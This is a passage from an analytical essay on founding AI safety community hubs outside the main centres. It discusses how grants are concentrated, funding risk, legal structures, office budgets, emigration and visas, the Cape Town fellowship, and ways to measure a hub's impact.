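The analysis has weaknesses. Its author said they had probably been refused money by one of the programmes. It also classified recipients by their connections, so a grant for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard counted towards Oxford.

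CEA replied that most members and many of the strongest groups were in Europe and the United States. It published the share of applications for Community Building Grants that it had accepted:

| Location of applicant | Accepted |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 80% |
| United States outside the Bay Area | 80% |
| Rest of the world | 65–70% |
| Rest of Europe | 60% |
| Bay Area | 50% |

These figures are little evidence that assessors marked down distant applicants. The critic thought the main difference was in who applied. CEA had announced the programme in only two places online, and allowed less than three weeks for applications in the second round. The programme's manager had already spoken to about half the applicants, and accepted 70% of those, compared with 50% of the others. He might have favoured people he knew, or the conversations might have put off people who were unlikely to succeed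 from applying.

A researcher who worked on the groups survey pointed out that Europe had half the groups but 72% of the new attendees, so counting groups made the grants look more lopsided than they were. Still, 72% is well below the 89.5% figure for grants. Another reader compared community building with venture capital, where investors also rely on personal contacts and good founders learn how to reach investors. The critic's supporters replied that a company can move to California to be near investors, but a group for Nairobi has to stay in Nairobi.

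In 2019, CEA gave groups $83,000 in small grants for events and running expenses, and about a fifth of that went to Asia. Groups there could get help paying for a retreat, but hardly any had an organiser funded by a Community Building Grant.

Grants are less concentrated now, although the published lists do not show how much each group receives. Coefficient Giving's open careers call is better evidence of the role of networks. Its staff had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, but they received nearly 500. Many of the strongest came from outside effective altruism, including several from organisations the staff had never heard of. The grant-makers had evidently been missing good projects. A funder who wants to support hubs in Africa or Asia should therefore advertise there, accept applications all year and speak to every serious applicant.

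### Depending on one foreign funder

In 2024, the leaders of groups in Sweden, the Netherlands and New York reported on the EA Forum that most regional organisations got 70 to 100% of their money from institutional funders, typically through grants of six to twelve months. Many of these grants paid a named person's salary directly, so the organisation could not build up savings and might lose the money if that person left.

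Funding can be interrupted for reasons unrelated to a group's work. In June and July 2025, CEA paused payments to groups and EA Funds stopped processing new grants while both separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed them. A hub that paid its organiser from month to month would have needed a reserve to wait out the pause, and three months' salary ($9,000 at the Cape Town rate) would have been enough.

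Suppose a funder has an 80% chance of renewing a grant each year. A hub with one such grant has about an even chance of losing it within three years. If the hub has two equal grants from funders who decide independently, the chance of losing both in a given year is 4%, but the chance of losing exactly one is 32%, so the hub would need to be able to run on half its budget for a while.

The funders also have to be independent of each other. Coefficient Giving supplies money for Community Building Grants, so a group with grants from both depends on the same donor for both. Adding a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund helps less than it seems to, because the same manager will probably decide on both that fund's grants and Community Building Grants. As the hedging model showed, a hub that shares its main donor with the wider field gives the field little protection if that donor fails.

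Dependence also affects what a hub does. The Swiss organiser admits that groups "do what gets funded". A hub in Nairobi with no other income may drop a project that Kenyan officials value if its donor in California prefers career advice. Local money also brings pressures, especially when it comes from a government. But a hub that gets a fifth of its budget locally can at least keep an organiser for one day a week while it looks for more funding.

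### Registering, finding a sponsor or joining a university

**A local organisation** can sign a lease, employ people and apply for public grants in its own country, but it needs a board, yearly accounts and someone who understands local tax law. The Czech group registered an association in 2016, while the group in Hong Kong existed for about eight years before it had its own company. A group has little reason to register before it has money to hold or a contract to sign.

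**A fiscal sponsor**, such as the one AI Safety South Africa uses, usually charges 5 to 10% of a project's income to handle its money and accounts. A founder can often begin within weeks, and donors who must give to a registered charity can fund the project. But the sponsor legally controls the money, and problems at the sponsor can delay payments, as the separation from Effective Ventures did. A sponsor abroad may also be unable to offer an employment contract under local law, so the organiser may have to work as a contractor.

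A national group can be the sponsor for newer projects. EA Switzerland hosted what became Pivotal Research until it could manage alone. The Swiss organiser warns that a project with its own registration is still not independent if another organisation raises its money and runs its payroll.

A university that hosts a hub already has a payroll, rooms and a name that officials know. But it may keep part of each grant, hire slowly and restrict what staff can publish. If the professor who supports the project leaves, their successor may not want it. Founders should agree with the university in writing on who keeps the mailing list, teaching material and unspent money if the project moves.

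### Two countries with strict rules on foreign money

**India.** The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires an organisation to register with the Home Ministry before it accepts donations from abroad. To register, it normally has to be at least three years old and to have spent at least 1.5 million rupees, about $17,000, on its main activities over those three years. A newer organisation can instead apply for permission to receive a specific sum from one named donor. Foreign donations must first arrive in an account at one particular branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi.

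Amendments in 2020 made two other common arrangements difficult. An organisation may no longer pass foreign donations on to another, so an Indian charity cannot receive a foreign grant and forward it to a new hub, though it can run the hub as its own project. An organisation may also spend no more than 20% of its foreign donations on administration. Some teaching and research salaries do not count towards this limit, but if officials treated an organiser's pay as administration, a hub that spent most of its budget on one salary would exceed the limit.

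AI Safety India receives a Community Building Grant, so a new founder in Delhi could ask its staff how they arranged to receive it. The founder should also pay an Indian accountant to check the current rules, because mistakes can lead to prosecution.

**China.** To register with the police, a foreign NGO needs an approved Chinese body to supervise it and must have operated elsewhere for at least two years. If it works through a Chinese partner instead, the partner informs the police beforehand and the project can last up to a year. The law treats organisations from Hong Kong as foreign.

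Chinese people and organisations are also barred from accepting funds from a foreign NGO that has neither registered nor reported its project. A salary grant from London could therefore get an organiser in Shanghai into trouble, even if the organiser only runs a reading group. Exchanges between scientific institutions come under separate rules, so a university is a more promising partner for technical research. Concordia AI instead operates as a social enterprise.

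### The Singapore AI Safety Hub

A hub should fund its first salary before a shared office, because people need a reason to be in the city before they need a desk there. In Prague, organisers used a room in a teahouse for six years before opening a large building. The Singapore AI Safety Hub offered desks much earlier, but its first users already had jobs.

The Singapore AI Safety Hub opened as a co-working, events and community space. At its launch party, which 112 people attended, it presented members from five organisations, most of them based abroad: Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research, The Future Society and PlethorAI. The hub gave these organisations' staff in Singapore somewhere to meet, and their salaries came from their employers, so they did not depend on the hub's success.

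The party took place at 22 Cross Street, in the business district. Lorong AI, a government-backed space for people who work on AI, operates from a commercial co-working building at the same address. It has listed a paper club, run by the hub, that discussed research on the inner workings of the AI model Claude. This was probably work that Anthropic published in March 2025. If so, the hub was active well before it became a company. The hub registered as a company limited by guarantee on 29 December 2025, according to scam.sg, a site that compiles company records. Nonprofits commonly use this form because it has no shareholders.

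The hub's activities have since become more ambitious. A meeting with the training organisation BlueDot Impact drew 91 people, according to BlueDot's *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*. In September 2026 the hub began a residential fellowship. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* invited applications from researchers with strong technical records who would move to Singapore to study subjects such as loss of control and the governance of AI agents. HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* gives the end date as 4 December and lists Ryan Kidd, who helps run the large research programme MATS, as an adviser.

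The hub does not seem to have published its budget, how many desks are regularly used or what members achieved there. The fellowship has not finished. Attendance shows that many people in Singapore are interested, but some would have met at Lorong AI or a university anyway.

FAR.AI has announced its own office in the city (*FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*). This is good for the local field, and the hub may have helped by giving FAR.AI's staff a base, but the hub could now lose a tenant. Any shared office that helps organisations grow will lose some of them, so its managers need a steady supply of new users.

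The hub may also move eventually. W.Media's *Singapore to build Kampong AI, its first AI park* lists the hub among the organisations interested in a state-backed development, due by 2028, with room for up to 70 companies and 200 homes. Waiting for space in a development like this is less risky than signing a long lease alone.

### A budget for one organiser and ten desks in Prague

Prague is a convenient example because the organisers of Fixed Point published a price for desks there. The budget assumes a 100-square-metre office with room for ten desks, a small meeting room and a kitchen. The rent and running costs are assumptions for an ordinary building outside the most expensive streets. The salary is also an assumption, and a founder should replace all three figures with actual offers.

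| Yearly item | Cost (euros) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser's pay before tax | 36,000 | Assumed, somewhat above the average Prague wage |
| Employer's social and health insurance | 12,200 | Czech rate of 33.8% |
| Two courses, a project weekend, socials and travel | 6,000 | Based on the courses and hackathons described earlier |
| Accounting and legal advice | 3,000 | Assumed |
| **Total without an office** | **57,200** | |
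| Rent | 21,600 | €18 per square metre a month |
| Service charges and energy | 7,200 | €6 per square metre a month |
| Internet, cleaning, insurance and repairs | 6,000 | Assumed |
| Furniture | 2,400 | €9,600 spread over four years |
| **Total with an office** | **94,400** | |

The office raises the cost of the hub by €37,200, or two-thirds. That is more than the organiser's pay before tax, so a funder could spend the same money on either ten desks or most of a second employee. If a fiscal sponsor kept 8% of the hub's income, the hub would have to raise about €102,600.

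Someone also has to let in visitors, collect fees and call the plumber. If this takes a fifth of the organiser's time, it costs another €9,600 a year.

The office is cheaper than renting desks singly when the number of desks in use exceeds the office's monthly cost divided by the price of one desk elsewhere. The office costs €3,100 a month, or about €3,900 with the organiser's time. Fixed Point's 2023 price was €880 a month, or about €720 for the desk alone, allowing €160 for lunches. The two lower desk prices are assumptions about ordinary co-working spaces.

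| Monthly price of a desk elsewhere | Desks in use before the office is cheaper | Including the organiser's time |
|---|---|---|
| €720 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| €400 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| €300 | Impossible | Impossible |

If a hub's members would otherwise pay Fixed Point's price, the office saves money once it is 50 to 60% full. If they would be happy with a €300 desk, the office costs more than it saves even when every desk is taken. The hub would then be paying extra to put colleagues together and hold evening events.

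A shared office may still be worthwhile, but sharing a room doesn't necessarily lead people to share ideas. At PEAKS, the office in Zurich that EA Switzerland uses, people who work on AI safety, charitable giving and community building get on well, but the Swiss organiser thinks their conversations contribute little to the content of their work. An office for people in one field would probably help their work more.

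Lack of local income also limits what a hub can recover in fees. If six people each paid €300 a month, the hub would receive €21,600 a year and still need another €15,600 for the office.

Leases are also risky because landlords often want a commitment of three to five years, while grants last one. Five years of rent and service charges on this office would come to €144,000. Until a hub has several years of funding, it can rent six desks in a commercial space, ask for them to be in the same room, and give up some desks if people leave. At €300 a month each, the desks would cost €21,600 a year. The hub could borrow a university room for larger events.

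## Emigration, visas and jobs that let people stay

An office is useful only if people stay to use it, but a hub's most capable members are the most likely to get jobs elsewhere. When a researcher trained in Manila joins an organisation in London, the field usually gains, because few jobs in the Philippines would have used that researcher's skills. But the Manila group loses someone who could have taught its next course, and if enough people leave, nobody will be able to run the course.

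### What the field gains and the hub loses

*Small EA Groups and Invisible Impact*, by a member of the Edinburgh group, argues that organisers undervalue the people who leave. Members who stay describe their work at monthly meetings, but the group no longer sees what those who move to Oxford are doing, even if they achieve more. Some people in Edinburgh, including the author, felt that Oxford was "taking" their best members. The author came to see this as tribalism and suggested inviting former members back to give talks and advice. The essay does not settle whether someone who stays and recruits others does more good than someone who leaves for a more productive job.

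An organiser of AI Safety Brisbane said that the group openly expects some members to leave for London or the Bay Area, and that nobody had objected. The organiser was considering planned handovers, like those student groups use when members graduate. An organiser in Hungary thought it was wrong to push people to leave or stay, and expected many to stay for personal reasons.

*The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, by an organiser in Vancouver, takes the opposite view. It says that before 2019, the Berkeley rationality community was recruiting the best people from other cities faster than those cities could replace them. Seattle lost at least half a dozen members in less than two years, including organisers, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for over a year. Another participant said that New York's community had collapsed for years. In Melbourne, the only one of these cities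 outside the core regions, most of the leading members left at about the same time.

Few people in Vancouver could move to the Bay Area, because Canadians had difficulty getting permanent residence in the United States. But several came home from visits there convinced that they could not build anything comparable, so a distant hub may weaken a local group even if nobody leaves. A reader replied that people feel low after any intense workshop, including those who live in Berkeley.

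These are one organiser's impressions and other people's recollections. All four communities recovered. The author had heard of others that never did, but doesn't name them. The problem may also have eased. After the pandemic, another member of the community observed that organisers were still leaving, but for jobs elsewhere or because they had become parents.

The centres also have reason to worry about emigration, because they need recruits from other cities. *Changes in Community Dynamics* warns that if too many groups lose their organisers at once, the whole supply of newcomers may collapse.

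A hub whose members all emigrate also does not protect the field against disruption in its main cities. Its former members work in those cities, so a hostile government or an earthquake there would affect them too. They could move home afterwards, but they would have no organisation to return to. Emigrants therefore count as successes for a founder who wants to train people for the field, but not for one who wants to preserve capacity elsewhere.

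### How departures change a community's size

Suppose r people join a community each year and a share d of its members leaves. If it has N members this year, next year it will have

(1 − d)N + r

The community stops changing size when the number of people leaving, dN, equals the number joining, r, which gives N = r/d. With 12 people joining and 30% leaving, it settles at 12/0.3 = 40 members.

The table starts with a community of 40 and changes one thing at a time. In the last two columns the organiser leaves, and only four people a year join until someone takes over.

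| Year | Departures halved to 15% | Recruits doubled to 24 | Organiser leaves, no successor | Organiser leaves, successor after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 52 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 51 | 60 | 26 | 26 |
| 3 | 55 | 66 | 22 | 30 |
| 5 | 62 | 73 | 18 | 35 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 | 13 | 40 |

Halving the departure rate or doubling recruitment would grow the community from 40 members to 80. Doubling recruitment gets there faster, but halving the departure rate produces a more experienced community. About 49 of its 80 members will have belonged for at least three years, compared with 27 of 80 if recruitment doubles and 14 of the original 40.

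A hub can keep people longer without sending fewer abroad. A hub that gains 12 people a year will settle at 40 members if 30% leave annually, or at 80 if 15% leave, and 12 people will leave each year in either case. At the lower rate they leave later and with more experience, so the field mainly loses time. That loss is serious for someone who expects AI to transform the world within three years, but small for someone who expects it to take decades.

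Losing the organiser does lasting damage. Even if a successor arrives after two years and recruits as well as before, the group is still five members short three years later. Groups can avoid this. One New York organiser spent the year before moving to Berkeley finding and training replacements, and a year later several people were running the meetups. In Austin, Texas, two friends ran the meetup together, so it continued when one of them moved.

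The calculation is too optimistic in some ways. It assumes that a shrinking group recruits as effectively as a large one, although many newcomers join through friends. It also assumes that departures are evenly spread, but friends often leave together, as they did in Melbourne. The calculation also counts people who lose interest but stay in the city as leaving, and they may well outnumber the emigrants. An organiser should find out which kind of departure is more common before spending money to prevent emigration.

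### Research on skilled emigration

Economists have studied the same dilemma for whole countries. Gibson and McKenzie (2012), in *The Economic Consequences of 'Brain Drain' of the Best and Brightest*, traced the top school-leavers of Ghana, Micronesia, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea and Tonga. Many had emigrated, and many had come back. The migrants' own gains in income were at least ten times as large as any other effect of their emigration. Most migrants from the poorer countries sent money home. They also told people at home about jobs and courses abroad, but seldom shared much knowledge with governments or businesses there.

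A hub should expect the same from its former members. They will readily help a friend apply to a programme in London, which leads to more departures. They are less likely to help with local research unless someone asks them to do something specific, such as supervise one project for three months.

In *Brain Drain or Brain Bank?* (2011), Agrawal and colleagues used citations in Indian patents to study how emigration affects inventors who stay. They found that it reduced these inventors' access to knowledge on balance, because losing nearby colleagues outweighed gaining contacts abroad. But contacts abroad were especially valuable for India's most-cited inventions. This suggests that a research group in Bengaluru could benefit a great deal from one well-placed former colleague in Berkeley, as long as enough people remain in Bengaluru to use what they learn.

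Emigration can increase the number of trained people at home. When the United States made more visas available to foreign nurses, far more Filipinos studied nursing. Abarcar and Theoharides estimated that the Philippines gained nine additional licensed nurses for each one who left. The prospect of a job in London might similarly attract students in Manila to an AI safety course. But students who never got a job abroad would probably leave the field, because Manila has hardly any AI safety employers, whereas Filipino nurses who don't emigrate can work in a local hospital.

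National averages are also a poor guide to a community of 40. The Philippines has many nursing colleges, and none depends on one nurse, but a hub may have two organisers and five members abroad. How emigration affects the hub therefore depends on who those people are and whether they stay in touch. The studies are better evidence of how emigrants tend to behave than of whether a particular hub will survive.

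### Visas for moving and for visiting

Most foreign graduates who take a specialist job in the United States need an H-1B visa. Employers enter a lottery for 85,000 places a year, although universities and some research nonprofits are exempt from the limit. In September 2025 the government introduced a rule, initially for twelve months, requiring a $100,000 payment with many new applications for people living abroad. A small nonprofit could hardly pay that for a junior researcher. The O-1 visa has no annual limit, but it requires an outstanding record, which few people have at the end of their first fellowship.

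People may be unable even to visit another country because of their nationality. In January 2026 the United States suspended visitor, student and exchange visas for most applicants from more countries, including Nigeria, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Three of the 17 cities in the Global South hackathon (Dodoma, Lusaka and Harare) are in these countries.

Moving to Britain costs less. Since July 2025 the Skilled Worker visa has normally required a salary of at least £41,700, with lower limits for some recent graduates. At 2025 rates, a worker on a three-year visa paid £769 to apply and £1,035 a year towards the health service, nearly £3,900 in total. The employer paid further charges. Researchers with a strong record can apply for a Global Talent visa without a job offer. ERA, a ten-week research programme in Cambridge, offers visa support and a £10,000 stipend. Both countries change their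 rules often, and EY's *Global immigration trends and highlights January to March 2026* (2026) describes closer checks in the main destination countries, so a hub should look up the current fees before promising anyone help.

Short visits also matter to a hub, because organisers meet partners and employers at conferences. The best evidence on visa refusals comes from global health. Springer Nature Communities' *Visa-friendly venues for global health meetings* describes long waits for appointments and demands for bank statements, tax returns and proof of owning a house. A student organiser in Lagos is unlikely to have all of these documents.

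Help from the host country does not solve the problem. The German authorities agreed to a quick visa procedure for the AIDS 2024 conference, but according to Devex's *How visa laws hamper development work and what to do about it*, only 85% of scholarship recipients got the visa they needed to attend. If that rate applied to two organisers independently, there would be a 28% chance that at least one could not go. TimesLIVE's *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (2025) describes an activist who learned three or four days before his conference that Germany had refused him a visa, too late to appeal. A record of returning home may not help either. Citizen Digital's *African, Asian experts denied EU visas for major midwives summit* quotes a Ugandan affected by the refusals who had visited Sweden within the past year and left on time.

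Holding the meeting somewhere else is more reliable. In 2018, Canada refused visas to many African researchers who planned to attend a leading machine-learning conference in Montreal. ICLR, another major conference in the field, met in Rwanda in 2023. Such moves are still unusual in other fields. A review cited by TimesLIVE found that only 4% of more than 100 health conferences over three decades took place in poorer countries.

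A regional conference can still exclude people from the region. Nigerians, for example, need a visa to visit South Africa. Organisers could choose a host country after checking its entry rules for the nationalities they expect, and set the date early enough for people to appeal a visa refusal.

### Jobs that let people stay

People who are good at organising often want to work in the field, and move to where the jobs are. The Hungarian organiser hoped employers would stop asking people to relocate for work they could do remotely. They also suggested founding more organisations in cheaper countries, where people could gain experience before joining an international one, though this might suit animal welfare better than AI safety. In the calculation above, first jobs at such organisations lower the share of people who leave each year, even if everyone leaves eventually.

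**Remote jobs** let people earn a foreign salary without needing a visa. But the research on scientific teams showed that remote colleagues tend to have less say in what a project is about. A remote job also disappears if the employer abroad fails, so it is little use as a hedge against such failures. And a full-time remote employee may have no more time for the local group than someone who has emigrated. Employers who want recruits from a region could give their remote staff there half a day a week to teach or mentor locally.

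**Academic posts** depend less on the centres, although foreign grants may pay for them. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security's *About the Hub* advertises doctoral and research assistant positions at the University of Cape Town. It lists 15 honours students (in a fourth year of study, taken after a bachelor's degree), four master's students and one doctoral student as members. Unless the university creates more senior posts, most of the 15 will have to look elsewhere for their next position.

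**Research contracts** can create jobs sooner. AI Safety South Africa won $134,000 from a British government fund to study methods of testing AI, according to Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. People in Cape Town lead and do the work. At the Cape Town pay rate described earlier, the money would employ one person for nearly four years before overheads.

Training can also lead to unpaid local work. Of the 24 people who attended Condor Camp's November 2024 programme in South Africa, a third applied for entry-level positions elsewhere, and two reached the later stages of selection. According to a progress report on Manifund, a quarter of the attendees started local projects, including the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. On these numbers, the camp did more for South African groups than for employers abroad.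 But student groups are harder to sustain than to start, and the camp's organisers wrote the report.

### The Cape Town fellowship

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran from January to April 2026, is the most ambitious attempt so far to bring paid AI safety research to an African city. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme with the University of Cape Town and two foreign partners, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Principles of Intelligence. The foundation provided funding and oversaw the research, and the programme was modelled on Principles of Intelligence's own fellowship.

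Ten people took part in Africa's first Cooperative AI fellowship, out of more than 1,000 who applied. They came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Their mentors worked at institutions abroad, including Google DeepMind, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, while research managers in Cape Town gave guidance and career advice. The programme opened with a retreat and ended with a showcase at the university for more than 80 guests.

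The *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* advertised $3,000 a month plus accommodation, meals on working days and help with travel. It promised at least 30% of its places, or three of the ten, to South Africans. The other fellows needed visitor visas, and the organisers helped with extensions but did not sponsor anyone. One aim was to give researchers an alternative to countries with strict visa rules. For example, the United States had barred most Sudanese citizens since June 2025, so a programme in Berkeley probably could not have admitted a fellow from Sudan.

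Manifund gives the planned cost as about $20,500 per fellow, or $205,000 for ten. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 people, because fellows learn from one another, but in late 2025 they had money for only six. Stipends made up 46% of the budget, accommodation 10% and research managers' salaries 9%. Those salaries came to about $18,000 of the ten-fellow budget, so little of the money paid for local jobs. $205,000 would pay for a full-time organiser in Cape Town for more than five years.

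The fellowship quickly produced serious work. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents interview people and then take part in group decisions on their behalf. The paper *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) reports on 140 deliberations. Agents wrote more similar opinions when they relied on what they already knew about their users than when they first interviewed them on the topic. In one case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The result is tentative because only 33 opinions in the comparison came from such interviews.

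The two fellows are the paper's first authors, ahead of a research manager in Cape Town and mentors from MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation. This is a good sign, since junior researchers supervised remotely can end up carrying out other people's ideas. Working in the same city may have made it easier for the fellows to develop their own.

It is less clear what the fellows did next. By late July, Low and Duys described themselves in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* as co-founders of Habermolt and senior software engineers at Change.org, a petition website, but they may have had those jobs before the fellowship. Yves asked in *Beyond single-agent safety* for donations to continue research begun in Cape Town and submit it to a conference in September. Akash Kundu was in the last year of a computer science degree when he presented early findings at *Similarity as a Signal*,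 a ShockLab seminar in the city. Leo Hyams, who directs AI Safety South Africa, called the outcomes "phenomenal", but six months is too short to know how many fellows will work in the field. Some may go on to another fellowship first, as 11.1% of participants did in an analysis of more than 600 people from nine programmes.

Most of the fellows came from abroad on short visits, so in the calculation above nearly all of them leave within the year. The fellowship strengthens the hub only through what remains, such as experienced research managers, contacts with mentors and any South African fellows who find local work. The advertisement mentioned possible posts at the University of Cape Town after the fellowship. A funder who wants to keep more people in the city could pay for one-year positions at the university for two or three fellows each round. At $36,000 each, two positions would cost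 about a third as much as the whole fellowship.

Principles of Intelligence will hold its PIBBSS fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. About 20 visiting researchers will take part, most of whom have doctorates or are working towards them, so local students will have a large group of possible mentors in the city for three months.

### Trainees who work on AI capabilities

Some people emigrate to do work that their trainers think makes the world less safe. In 2023, the Condor Camp organiser described people from low- and middle-income countries who were convinced by arguments about AI risk, went abroad for fellowships, and then joined AI companies to help make systems more capable. The organiser also had at least three conversations at an effective altruism conference with people who wanted to build AI applications. These cases made the organiser more worried that field-building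 might do harm overall.

The essay gives no count of these people or of the trainees who stayed in safety work. Some of those who joined an AI company might have done so anyway. Their jobs are also hard to classify because, as the organiser acknowledged, research on a model's inner workings can make it both safer and more capable. A trainee who builds a booking app for a clinic in Recife should not count as a failure, because that work has almost no effect on the most advanced systems.

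Suppose a course leads five people into safety research and two into capabilities work, none of whom would have entered either field otherwise. The course does more good than harm unless each capabilities worker does at least two and a half times as much harm as each safety researcher does good. That seems unlikely for a junior engineer at a company with thousands of staff, especially since the safety field is so small that each extra researcher matters more. But one exceptional recruit could outweigh several ordinary ones. People who think that joining a leading AI company is wrong in itself will not accept this kind of calculation.

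The risk is probably higher where trainees have few other options. A graduate in São Paulo who has spent six months learning to train models may find no safety job at home and be unable to get a visa for one abroad. An AI company, meanwhile, might offer a good salary and an immigration lawyer. A paid research post in São Paulo would give that graduate another choice. Organisers can also discuss the difference between safety and capabilities work before people start applying for jobs, and ask former participants a year later what work they are doing.

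## Judging whether a hub works

Most hubs report figures that are easy to count, such as event attendance. Attendance helps an organiser plan the next event, but a funder usually wants to know whether more people now do useful work. A hub can start to find out by asking former participants what they are doing a year later. Someone who values the hub as a hedge wants to know whether it would survive a bad year. These questions need separate measures, because a hub can do well on one and badly on another.

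| What to measure | Examples | Most useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Attendance, newcomers who come back | Choosing which events to repeat | Free food or a famous speaker can fill a room |
| Progress | New skills, finished projects, published work | Improving a course and finding people ready for harder work | Able people might have learned as much elsewhere |
| Careers | People in relevant work a year or more later | Deciding whether to fund a training hub | The numbers are small, and some people would have entered the field anyway |
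| Resilience | People who could take over, months of money left without the main grant | Deciding whether the hub could preserve capacity | A group can survive for years while doing very little |

A hub's events can attract as many people as expected even when far fewer people than expected make large changes to their careers or giving. *Lessons from a full-time community builder* evaluates the year from June 2016 in which Effective Altruism London first paid a full-time organiser, Sam Hilton. The group had predicted what he would add to the work of its volunteers. It expected 400 to 800 extra people at events and afterwards estimated 600. It also expected 30 to 85 people to make a very large change, such as starting a new career or pledging to donate a tenth of their income, but afterwards estimated that 12 had done so.

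The group had based the second prediction on surveys. Some respondents had scored its events 8 out of 8 for effect on their behaviour, but could give no clear evidence of a change when questioned. Monthly attendance rose by 60% during the year, but the group found no sign that behaviour was changing faster, though its data were noisy.

Return visits are a better measure of activity than attendance. Of the 263 newcomers at London's social events, 48 (18%) came to another event within 50 days, compared with 15 of the 221 newcomers at talks (7%). An organiser who looked only at attendance would have thought the two kinds of event attracted people about equally well.

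A programme can also be close to collapse without its attendance figures showing it. AI Safety Camp puts people new to the field into small research teams with a mentor. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, its organisers reported that 130 people had joined 26 projects in the current round, but that their own savings were running out. They warned that a programme is hard to restart once its organisers have moved on. The camp did run again.

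### The Bogotá survey

Sixteen people from the Bogotá hub answered Apart's survey after its June 2026 hackathon. All were satisfied, and 15 said they had become significantly more interested in AI safety. Fourteen said they were actively trying to move into the field, and one more already worked in it.

Of the 16 people who answered the survey, 14 (88%) said they were trying to move, but they were only 42% of the 33 people who attended on the first day. If everyone who did not answer was also trying to move, the true share would be 94%. It is probably below 88%, because people who enjoyed the weekend and stayed to the end had more reason to fill in the form.

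People who intend to enter a field also may not end up working in it. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that trying to move into the field can be worthwhile even when the attempt will probably fail, and notes that no data are available on how many attempts succeed. If one in five of the Bogotá respondents succeeded, that would be about three new careers, and some of those people might have entered the field without the hub.

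Some participants may already have been looking for AI safety jobs before the hackathon, since the organiser had favoured applicants who knew something about the field. Of the thirteen people who answered a survey beforehand, two had published work in the field and nine had at most taken a course or read about it. The organiser does not say how many were already job hunting.

The answers about projects are more useful because an organiser could check them in six months by asking to see what people had produced. Nine of the 16 were continuing their project or starting related work, and five more planned to do so when they had the resources. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the organiser himself advises caution about the combined figure of 14.

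### What to ask after twelve months

A follow-up in June 2027 could ask everyone who attended the Bogotá weekend:

- What is your main work now, who pays for it, and how many hours a week do you spend on AI safety?
- What have you finished since the event, and where can we see it?
- Which jobs, courses and fellowships did you apply for, and which accepted you?
- What were you planning before the event, and what would you probably be doing now if it had not happened?
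- Which other people or programmes influenced you?
- Do you still live in the area, and have you helped anyone else enter the field?
- If you lost interest or stopped applying, why?

A hub should ask people about their current work and plans when they first apply, and save the answers, because a year later many will not remember accurately what they had intended. Even honest people find it hard to say what they would have done without the hub. LEAN noted that someone who credits a local group with their pledge might have met the same ideas elsewhere, and that someone who feels sure they would have stayed involved alone might be wrong.

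The organiser should also follow up with people who don't reply. Calling all 33 for 20 minutes each would take 11 hours. If people gave permission at registration, the organiser could also check their public profiles and publications. In the lowest estimate, anyone who still can't be traced should count as not having entered the field.

People who were accepted but did not come, about 27 in Bogotá, are also worth asking. Those who lost interest are a poor comparison, but one of the strongest accepted applicants missed the weekend for compulsory polling station duty. Someone kept away by chance like this is probably as keen as those who attended, though a single hub will have very few such cases.

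### Cost per additional career

A funder can combine a hub's costs and results in one figure:

cost per additional career = C / (E × a)

Here C is the total cost, including unpaid time, E is the number of people who entered the field, and a is the share of them who would not have entered without the hub. If a hub costs $60,000 and five of its members enter the field, half of whom would not have entered without it, the hub has produced 2.5 additional careers at $24,000 each.

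The result depends heavily on a, which is the hardest of the three figures to know:

| Share who would not have entered otherwise | Additional careers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | $120,000 |
| 25% | 1.25 | $48,000 |
| 50% | 2.5 | $24,000 |
| 75% | 3.75 | $16,000 |
| 100% | 5 | $12,000 |

The last row shows the result when an organiser takes credit for every entrant. The figures are assumed. BAISH reports similar totals for grants and full-time roles, but its grant total excludes volunteers' time and may include salaries it has not yet paid, so $24,000 is not an estimate for Buenos Aires.

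Leaving out unpaid time makes a hub look cheaper than it is. Effective Altruism London spent £19,510 in the year it evaluated, or about £1,600 for each of the 12 large changes it thought the funding had caused. Adding gifts in kind and the higher salary Hilton could have earned raises the total to £34,800, or £2,900 per change. That total still excludes the volunteers' time.

The estimate varies widely even for a programme with good records. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, a study the camp's organisers commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, Holton and Yagudin checked the publications of 101 people who had attended three online camps. Excluding work on their camp projects, 21 had published on AI for the first time since the camp. Eight of those 21 (7.9% of the 101) had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields.

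Holton and Yagudin also surveyed former participants, and 4 of the 24 who answered (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal. If nobody else among the camp's 249 participants would have said so, the share would be 1.6%. They settled on an estimate of 5 to 10%. On their assumptions, a camp for 100 people cost $60,000 to $300,000, or $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. The assessment had no comparison group, and it discloses that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

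The formula also counts all careers equally. A graduate adds little to the field by taking a job that someone just as good would otherwise have taken, but may add a great deal by starting an organisation in a city that has none. A hub with five entrants can describe each in a paragraph, so that a funder can judge directly how much each one adds.

### Estimating how many would have entered anyway

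One way to estimate a is to compare participants with applicants who were rejected. Suppose 20 people take a course and five of them enter the field within two years, as do two of the 20 applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about two of the five would have entered anyway. The course then accounts for three careers, a is 60%, and a $60,000 hub costs $20,000 per additional career.

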